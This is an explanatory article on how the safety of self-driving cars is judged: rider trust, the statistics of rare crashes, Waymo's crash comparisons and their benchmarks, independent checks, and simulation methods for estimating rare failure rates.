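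Such a warning is useful because the driver can act on it. Suppose the effort of taking over for one stretch of road counts as a loss of 1, and a perception failure counts as a loss of 100 if the driver has not taken over. The chance of failure is 0.1% on most stretches, but 5% on the one in 50 where glare affects the cameras. Without a warning, the average chance of failure is about 0.2%, so the expected loss is only 0.2 and taking over hardly seems worth the effort. With a reliable warning, the driver takes over only where there is glare, which reduces the expected loss there from 5 to 1.

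A passenger in a car without a steering wheel or pedals cannot act on the same warning, so the expected loss stays at 5. The warning may only add anxiety, as the revealed mistakes did in the Oxford simulator. A warning would be more useful before the trip, when somebody could still decide not to travel in heavy rain. During the trip, it should go to the car's fallback software or to a remote worker who can respond.

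A warning display is risky even for supervising drivers, who may come to treat a blank display as permission to relax. If the software fails to detect glare, as NHTSA suspects happened in some Teslas, the driver could be worse off than with no display. The display also has to be specific enough to help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites a study in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not their decisions, because people could not tell which answers were wrong among those with similar scores.

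### Riding experience, safety records and oversight

People who use robotaxis seem to base their trust on much more than explanations. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had ridden in robotaxis in Chinese cities, and took 22 rides themselves. The interviewees first tried robotaxis mainly because of low prices, recommendations from acquaintances and curiosity. Their trust then depended on their own rides, regulation and outside oversight, and the car's safety features, among other things.

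These riders still complained that the cars were not transparent enough, and wanted feedback that explained what was happening. But the interviews cannot show how much explanations matter compared with a good safety record. The riders were all between 19 and 29 and had chosen to use a robotaxi, so their views may differ from those of older people or people who refuse to ride in one.

Some participants in the Oxford caption study were more sceptical. One wanted "a proven track record of safety" before using an automated vehicle, and another said other people would have to use them for many years first. Even a clear explanation of why a car gave way at a junction does not provide that evidence.

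Personal experience can lead people to trust self-driving vehicles, but even the interviewee who had taken more than 100 rides had probably met few rare events. Comfort can also mislead people. Deng and He cite a survey in which trust depended more on comfort for daytime passengers, and more on the company's reputation and having some control over the ride for night-time passengers.

A safety record or a regulator's review can draw on far more driving than any passenger will experience. People can rely on either without understanding each decision the car makes, provided the company reports its failures and somebody independent checks the figures.

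## What road miles can and cannot show about rare crashes

The worst crashes are so rare that even a large fleet has few of them. In 2013, Americans drove about 92 million miles for each road death. To show that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, a company therefore needs either an enormous number of miles or a death rate far below the human one.

### What a record without crashes shows

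Statisticians usually model crashes as a Poisson process, which means that they happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per mile, the chance of no crash in n miles is

P(0) = exp(−λn)

A fleet with no crashes may simply have been lucky, so its true rate could be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a fleet would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

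exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Thirty million miles without a crash show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's crash rate is below one per 10 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

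A fleet moderately safer than human drivers would probably fail a test that required 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so a fleet with a 20% lower death rate would average 2.4. Its chance of having none is exp(−2.4), or about 9%.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

A fairer test allows some deaths and asks whether there are clearly fewer than human drivers would have had. Kalra and Paddock estimate the distance needed as

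n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the fleet's. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring a fleet safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a fleet that really is safer an 80% chance of passing.

Reliably detecting a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles. Human drivers would average 124 deaths over that distance and the fleet 99. The fleet's total would typically vary by about 10 (√99) through chance alone, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to detect reliably. Detecting a 5% improvement would take about 215 billion miles.

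Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate than small ones. If a fleet's death rate were 80% below the human rate, 580 million miles would give it more than an 80% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would average 6.3 deaths and the fleet 1.3.

Kalra and Paddock call even their figures optimistic, because they assumed that the death rate for human drivers is known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. The benchmark could therefore be out of date by the time a fleet completed the test.

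RAND researchers concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. At the time, Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, most of them after it opened its service to the public. That is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but the comparison means little unless there were no deaths.

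### Waymo's crashes through June 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The city figures also total three, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

A fleet with the same underlying risk could easily have had one crash or six instead of three. The usual 95% Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the true average were 0.6, three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.8, three or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing both limits by 58, the number of crashes expected at the human rate, gives 1% to 15% of that rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

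The table applies the same method to Waymo's two other main measures. The counts are calculated from its published percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These ranges cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. They assume the expected numbers are right, and most of the disagreement is about those numbers.

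A 100% reduction in serious crashes in one city can be very weak evidence of safety. Waymo reports this reduction for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have averaged about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, which is much stronger evidence because human drivers would have averaged about ten over the distance its cars drove there.

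Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% over 170 million miles in March (Waymo, 2026) to 94% over 220 million in June, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*. Both figures imply about three crashes, as does the latest one, over 271 million miles, so the percentage rose because the fleet drove more miles without another serious crash. This does not show that the software improved. At a constant rate of three crashes per 271 million miles, a fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of avoiding any in the last 100 million.

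The count of serious crashes may also rise later, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. One more serious crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

Waymo lets others check its calculations by publishing its miles in each area and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers. Its release notes also record corrections. In one, Waymo (2025) says that an earlier download wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injuries, although the rates on its website were correct.

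### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo calculates the benchmark crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, then makes several adjustments so that the benchmark is comparable to Waymo's own crash rate.

One way to compare robotaxis fairly with human drivers is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but comparing its one crash per 100 miles with their one per 200 would make it look twice as dangerous. The national human rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

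Another adjustment is for location, because crashes are more common in dense districts. The matched benchmark is

H = Σₖ wₖhₖ

where hₖ is the human crash rate in area k and wₖ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose the rate is 6 per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If people do a quarter of their driving downtown, the city average is 3. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving there, the matched benchmark is 5. A Waymo rate of 4 would be 33% worse than the city average but 20% better than the matched benchmark.

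Waymo also corrects its benchmark for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. Dividing the police count by 0.68 raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, so those benchmarks are probably slightly too low.

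The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so a Waymo car hit from behind at a red light still adds to Waymo's total. This avoids arguments about blame and includes crashes that odd driving might provoke, such as when a car brakes for no good reason and the driver behind hits it. The car that braked may not be legally at fault.

The comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car, because police data do not count untouched vehicles as crashed. If a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane and two other cars collided while avoiding it, Waymo's crash rate would not include that collision.

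The adjustments do not cover weather or time of day, though crashes are more common late at night. Waymo can suspend its service before a storm, as it did in the Bay Area in November, while the human figures include people who drove through storms. This difference probably favours Waymo a little.

The freeways that Waymo leaves out account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted.

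The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers. The first crash comparison covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The next, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

In the latest data, the reduction in crashes again varied by type. Human drivers would have averaged 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15, a reduction of 96%. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88, a reduction of 48%. A self-driving car can avoid running a red light, but it can do less to prevent an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind.

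### Independent counts and insurance claims

Waymo has a stake in these results, so outside analyses matter. The most detailed is *Rise of the machines*, which Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund.

The analysis started with 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024, taken from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Of these, 736 were actual crashes on public roads that involved the automated system.

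Many of these incidents were far too minor for a human driver to report. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver. Those 64 occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a range of 60% to 75%.

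The result depends heavily on these judgements. Driverless Waymo cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, so counting every crash would make their rate look 80% higher than that of human drivers. But the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they left out to cancel Waymo's lower crash rate in the final comparison. That seems unlikely, because they included the doubtful cases and most of the excluded ones appear to have been trivial. Waymo's own measurements are consistent with this. In 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

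This analysis is not fully independent either, because Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo for its mileage and crash reports. The reported mileage would have to be more than three times the true figure to explain the result. Failing to report crashes would breach a federal order, and serious crashes would be hard to hide.

The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The two analyses differ much more in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer. Teoh and colleagues also found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there.

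Much of that difference comes from the benchmark for human drivers. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's would be about 4.6, still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks almost agree without the correction.

The most likely explanation is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area around San Francisco, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but its result depends more on how well the data describe those districts. If Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes in San Francisco were also 3.6 times too high, the expected total for all five areas would fall from 58 to about 34, and three crashes would be a 91% reduction.

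In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The Poisson interval for a count of two crashes is 0.2 to 7.2, so the result is consistent with Waymo being either much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

Insurance claims offer another check, because they do not depend on what drivers tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies, which Waymo summarises on its safety page. In one, over 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% lower than for human drivers and there were no injury claims. In the other, over 25 million miles, property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower. Liability claims mostly reflect crashes for which somebody holds Waymo responsible, so they are closer to a measure of fault. But because Waymo was involved, these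 studies are less independent than the one from IIHS.

### Which human drivers should be the standard

The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that this is far too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that a car is not "safe" just because it crashes less often than people do. Comparing Waymo with all drivers shows how crashes might change if it replaced average human driving. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would better show whether it drives as well as it should, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

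Waymo had far fewer serious-injury crashes than even a much stricter benchmark would predict. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, the expected number would be 29, and Waymo's three would still be a 90% reduction. Three crashes would be consistent with no improvement only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

A related objection, from CleanTechnica, is that Waymo's cars are new and should be compared with new cars that have modern safety features. The larger Swiss Re study made this comparison and found that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Both reductions are only two percentage points smaller than those measured against all human-driven cars, so vehicle age probably explains little of the difference in claims.

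### Empty cars

Empty robotaxis have no occupants to injure, so they lower Waymo's injury rate even if its cars don't avoid more collisions. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those in which the Waymo had passengers.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It also points to airbags, which deploy whether or not anybody is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty cars cannot explain most of the improvement, though they may explain some of it.

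Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty. If a robotaxi drives 1.8 miles to replace one mile of human driving, and has 18% as many injury crashes per mile, it has 32% as many injury crashes overall. The reduction is then 68% instead of 82%. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the ride adds risk to the road without removing any human driving.

### New software and new cities

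Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Most of those miles are fairly recent, since nearly four-fifths came after the 56.7-million-mile study, but a good average over several years does not show that the latest update is safe.

Human drivers average 0.21 serious crashes per million miles in Waymo's areas, so under the zero-event bound a new version would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. At 4 million miles a week, that takes three and a half weeks. Injury crashes are much more frequent, at 3.77 per million miles for human drivers, so a sharp rise would show up within days. A small increase in a rare type of crash could go undetected for months.

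Evidence from one city may not apply to another. Waymo operates in 15 cities, but its comparison covers only five areas, and it notes that none of them has appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reported that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Good results in Phoenix are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform on an icy street in a northern city, even with the same sensors and software.

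### How many people have died

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving any company's driverless or supervised Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

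Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has too few miles for meaningful statistics on them. Its comparison through June 2026 includes three crashes with serious injury or worse, a category that includes deaths. At most three crashes were therefore fatal, though any still marked "unknown" could raise that limit.

The exact number matters a great deal. At the rate that Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have averaged about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. The chance of so few occurring by luck would be:

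| Fatal crashes | Chance of this many or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

If Waymo's vehicles had been involved in no more than one fatal crash, that would be reasonable evidence that they are involved in fatal crashes less often than human drivers, but three would be too many to support that conclusion. Even zero would not settle the question, because the human figure covers wider areas than Waymo serves. Waymo could make this comparison possible by publishing its count of fatal crashes each time it updates its other figures.

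A low rate of injury crashes makes a low death rate likely, because many of the same mistakes cause injuries and deaths. But the link could be weaker for self-driving cars than for human drivers. A self-driving car that avoids nearly all ordinary collisions could still have an unusual fault that kills someone.

### What other operators publish

Other American companies report crashes to NHTSA, but Waymo is the only one that regularly publishes its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The crash reports from 2021 to 2024 show how little can be concluded without them:

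| Company | Crashes in the IIHS sample | Judged worth reporting to police | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 18% |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 35% |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 19% |
| Others | 54 | 10 | 19% |

These figures include crashes with a human supervisor in the car. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had fewer crashes than Waymo but presumably also drove much less. Ten of Zoox's crashes were more serious, which would be a poor record over 1 million miles but an excellent one over 20 million. Cruise's higher share of more serious crashes suggests that its crashes tended to be more severe, but a company could also have a high share because it avoided minor ones.

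*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types because mileage data are missing. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a robotaxi company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, its cars may handle intersections particularly well. But the mix would stay the same if every type of crash became twice as common, so this method cannot show whether the company's cars are safer overall than human drivers.

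*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco using distances that Waymo and Cruise had reported to a California regulator. Waymo had driven about 1 million driverless miles and Cruise about 750,000. At human crash rates, the chance of a fatal crash over Cruise's distance would be less than 2%, so the comparison could cover only minor and moderate crashes.

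Baidu announces the distance Apollo Go covers, but a useful crash rate also requires a full count of crashes and a human benchmark for the same streets. Teoh and colleagues want companies in the United States to report their miles by month and location, and to state whether a human was supervising. They also want better crash reports, because reading hundreds of descriptions by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. NHTSA made some progress in June 2025 by raising its reporting threshold for minor damage.

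### A good average and a dangerous flaw

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish a system's average risk to society from its risk in a single scenario. The average is the sum of the risks in every kind of situation:

λ = Σᵢ eᵢqᵢ

Here eᵢ is how often situation i occurs per mile, and qᵢ is the chance that it ends in a serious crash. If eᵢ is very small, qᵢ can be very high without much effect on the total.

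Suppose a certain kind of flooded underpass appears once in 100 million miles. A human driver who meets it has a 1% chance of a serious crash, while a self-driving car has a 50% chance. The car is 50 times as dangerous there, but this adds only 0.005 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.011 to 0.016, and its reduction in serious crashes would still be about 92%.

The record might not reveal the flaw. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would on average meet such an underpass 2.7 times and have 1.4 serious crashes there, but there is about a 26% chance that it would have no serious crashes there. If the fleet later drove 2 billion miles a year, the same flaw would cause about ten serious crashes a year.

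Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eleven times in the autumn of 2026 without hitting anyone, so these incidents were not counted in crash rates. Recalls have revealed such flaws even while the average crash rate remained good.

The Poisson calculation assumes that crashes are independent, but a storm can expose many cars to the same hazard at once, and cars with identical software may all drive into the same flood. A fleet might go a year without a serious crash and then have five in an afternoon. Estimated ranges for the crash rate that assume independence are too narrow for this kind of risk.

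One response is to set a separate limit for each dangerous behaviour, as the safety standard ISO 21448 does. In its example for automatic emergency braking, unnecessary braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. But stricter limits take more driving to verify. If a developer divided the human death rate equally among ten kinds of failure, showing that each was below its limit would take 2.75 billion miles without a death from that cause.

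Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce this distance and found that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Simulation can produce a flooded underpass thousands of times, but only if engineers think to include one, and road driving sometimes reveals hazards that nobody considered.

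## Finding and measuring rare failures in simulation

Engineers simulate hazards such as flooded underpasses to find and fix failures, or to estimate how often failures would happen on the road. People often confuse the two. A search program that makes the car crash in 95% of its runs is very good at finding failures, but the 95% doesn't measure how often the car would crash on the road, because the program looks for situations that cause crashes. To estimate the real rate, engineers also need to know how often each simulated situation occurs in ordinary traffic.

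### How many runs plain simulation takes

Plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, draws situations at random with the frequencies they have in ordinary traffic. If k of n runs end in a crash, the estimated crash probability is k/n. When the true probability is p, this estimate is typically off by √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error e, which for small p is

e ≈ 1/√(pn), so n ≈ 1/(p e²)

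Estimating a crash probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% requires n = 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.01), or 100 million runs. About 100 of them would end in a crash, and the rest would provide very little information. The title of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) refers to the combination of very rare events and a vast number of possible situations. This combination also hampers machine learning, because ordinary traffic data contain hardly any crashes for a network to learn from.

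### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weighting the results to recover the true rate. Let x stand for everything random in a run, f(x) for its probability density in ordinary traffic, and g(x) for its density in the test. I(x) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The crash probability is

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx

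The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from g, in which each crash has the weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x). Engineers can therefore estimate p from n test runs as

p ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

If the test produces a situation 1,000 times as often as ordinary traffic does, each crash in that situation counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose the only random element in a run is an error in the measured distance to the car ahead. The error follows a standard normal distribution, and the car crashes whenever it exceeds 4.75 standard deviations. The crash probability is 1.02 in a million, so plain simulation needs about 98 million runs to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%.

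Engineers could instead draw the measurement error from a normal distribution centred on 4.75. The weight becomes

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4.75)²/2) = exp(11.28 − 4.75x)

About half the runs now end in a crash. A crash at 4.75 has a weight of about 0.000013, and a crash at 5.75 has a weight about 115 times smaller, because such a large error is that much rarer relative to how often the test produces it. The number of runs needed depends on how much the weighted results vary:

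n = (1/e²) × [E(w²I)/p² − 1]

E is the average over test runs. The bracketed term is 5.4, so reaching an error of 10% takes about 540 runs, roughly 180,000 times fewer than plain simulation needs.

### Missing another way to crash

Suppose the car also crashes when the measurement error falls below −4.5 standard deviations, because it then brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it. The probability of this is 3.4 in a million, so the true total is 4.4 in a million.

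Engineers who do not know about the rear-end crashes might still sample around 4.75. Each run would then have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of falling below −4.5, so they would almost certainly never see such a crash. They would estimate a crash probability of about one in a million and report an error of 10%, when the true probability is more than four times as high. More runs would shrink the reported error without correcting the estimate.

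The method is still mathematically unbiased. If the engineers repeated the test for long enough, a run would eventually fall below −4.5, and its weight of more than 10¹⁴ would raise the average. But that would take an impractical number of runs, so a proof that the method is unbiased gives little assurance that its estimate is accurate.

One precaution is to draw a fixed share ε of the runs from ordinary traffic, as Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*. No weight can then exceed 1/ε, and the test will eventually reach every kind of failure. But with ε at 10%, the rear-end crash would turn up only about once in 3 million runs. Searching for as many ways to crash as possible and then sampling around each is usually better.

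### Methods for rare failures

Researchers have developed several methods that need far fewer runs than plain simulation. They differ in what engineers must supply and in whether they produce a crash rate:

| Method | What engineers supply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator and a probability model of disturbances | Disturbances that cause crashes, but no rate |
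| Diffusion-based failure sampling | The same, plus a measure of how close each run came to a crash | A varied set of failures, but no rate |
| Subset simulation | The same as for diffusion-based failure sampling | A crash probability and example crashes |
| Extreme value theory | Measurements of near misses, from the road or a simulator | An estimated crash rate, but no example crashes |
| Dense learning | A traffic model and a driving system to test | Dangerous simulated traffic, and a crash rate after weighting |

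In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning program adds a disturbance at every time step and learns which ones lead to a crash. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, reward each disturbance a with log f(a), which is lower for unlikely disturbances. A run that ends without a crash brings a penalty of α + c·d, where d is the closest the vehicles came to each other and α and c are constants. Because the penalty shrinks as the vehicles get closer, it guides the program towards a crash before it has caused one.

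Diffusion-based failure sampling starts with random sequences of disturbances. A diffusion model, a type of neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples, learns to generate similar sequences. The software simulates the new sequences, keeps the ones that came closest to a crash, and retrains the model on them. After several rounds, some of the sequences cause crashes. Because the model learns a range of dangerous sequences, the failures it finds tend to be more varied than those from adaptive stress testing, which often keeps finding the same pattern.

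### A test on a commercial truck

Warner and colleagues, of Stanford University and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, tried both methods on a commercial truck planner. In their simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while errors distort the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. The typical error grows with distance and is 2 metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead.

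| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | – | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% |

Only the plain simulation result is much use for estimating how often the truck would crash. It had no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the zero-event bound used for road miles puts the probability of a collision below about 0.15% per cut-in, if the assumed errors are realistic. The other percentages measure how well each search works. Despite the paper's title, Warner and colleagues do not weight their results to estimate a crash rate.

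Diffusion-based sampling found fewer failures, but they involved much more probable errors. It produced nine collisions and ten near misses. Four of the collisions were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s². The other five were planner failures.

The failures from adaptive stress testing were similar to one another. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 of them into three patterns, and replaying these patterns caused a crash in every scenario they tried. Errors in the direction of the road mattered more than sideways errors. This can help engineers improve the truck's perception or make its planner more tolerant of errors.

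The probabilities are doubtful because the model treats errors at different time steps as independent, while real sensor errors tend to persist. Suppose a measurement is off by two standard deviations for 50 steps in a row. This is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than no error if the errors are independent, but only about seven times less likely if one misaligned sensor causes all 50. The search could therefore treat an ordinary sensor fault as practically impossible.

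### Estimating a crash rate from near misses

Subset simulation, as Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, splits a very small probability into a product of larger ones. If d is the closest the car comes to another vehicle, then

P(crash) = P(d < d₁) × P(d < d₂ | d < d₁) × … × P(crash | d < dₘ)

Engineers might begin with 1,000 ordinary runs and find that the closest 100 came within 8 metres. They make small random changes to those 100 until they have 1,000 new runs that all come within 8 metres, choosing which changes to accept so that these runs appear in the same proportions as they would in ordinary traffic. The closest 100 of these might come within 5 metres. If a tenth of the runs pass each stage and those that pass the sixth are crashes, the crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

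If the runs were independent, reducing the error to 10% would take about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,000 in total. The true number is higher because the new runs are variations on old ones, so they resemble each other.

The method also needs a measure that changes gradually on the way to a crash. A car that usually detects a stopped lorry and halts 10 metres short, but occasionally fails to detect it, may have no near misses before it hits one. Selecting the runs that stopped closest would then not help engineers find the failure.

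Extreme value theory extrapolates from near misses to crashes without simulating the crashes. Let X measure how dangerous an event was. For a high threshold u, the chance that X exceeds u by more than y often follows the formula

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly extreme events thin out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/β).

Suppose a fleet records 500 events in a million kilometres in which a car had to brake harder than 4 m/s² to avoid a crash, and that a crash is unavoidable when the required braking exceeds 8 m/s². If β is 0.5 and ξ is zero, the expected number of crashes over that distance is 500 × exp(−8), or about one every 6 million kilometres. If ξ is 0.1, the rate is about one every 700,000 kilometres, and if ξ is −0.1, about one every 20 billion. An estimate of ξ from 500 events is typically off by about 0.04,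 so the data could be consistent with any of these crash rates.

Betschinske and colleagues describe more encouraging results by Åsljung and colleagues, who applied the theory to ordinary driving. Their crash estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than waiting for crashes would have. But the estimates depended strongly on how the researchers measured danger. The extrapolation also assumes that crashes have the same causes as near misses, which may not be true of a car that brakes well for everything it detects and crashes only into objects it fails to detect.

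### Training traffic to be dangerous

Simulated drivers can also create rare situations. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the vehicles around a test car to drive normally most of the time and dangerously at chosen moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the network only had to cause crashes, because almost none of the training data contained danger. The researchers therefore removed the 99.3% of time steps at which a crash was not an imminent possibility and joined the rest together. The network then learned successfully.

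To measure a crash rate, Feng and colleagues rewarded the network for reducing the variation in the weighted estimate, rather than simply for causing crashes. This way, fewer runs would give a precise answer.

The method was tested on a simulated two-lane highway where the car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million 400-metre drives. Plain simulation took 190 million drives to measure this rate to within 30%. In the trained traffic, the car crashed about once in 310 drives, and weighting those crashes gave the same rate with the same precision after 91,000 drives, about 2,100 times fewer.

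In one version of the training, Feng and colleagues collected the training data from the traffic behaviour that the network was still learning. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the crash rate estimated for the car using the finished traffic was too low. The example with the missed rear-end crashes showed the same danger, but here the researchers could detect the error by comparing the estimate with the crash rate in 234 million ordinary drives.

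A related method, which Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, calculates which vehicle should behave dangerously. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a recent version:

1. For each vehicle near the test car, the software lists the possible manoeuvres and their probabilities in ordinary traffic.
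2. It multiplies each probability by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash with the test car.
3. It selects the vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. All the other vehicles continue to drive normally.
4. It divides the ordinary probability of the chosen manoeuvre by its probability in the test, and multiplies these ratios over the run to get the weight.

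For example, if a driver runs a particular red light once in 100,000 times and the software raises this to once in 100, each resulting crash has a weight of 0.001.

The crash estimates in step 2 come from a model of human driving, because outside testers may not know how the car's software works. The tests therefore focus on situations that are hard for people and may include too few that are hard only for the car. Yang and colleagues try to correct for differences between the model and the car by updating their predictions with the car's own test results.

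### Results for open-source driving software

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this environment to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system. The system drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Its estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

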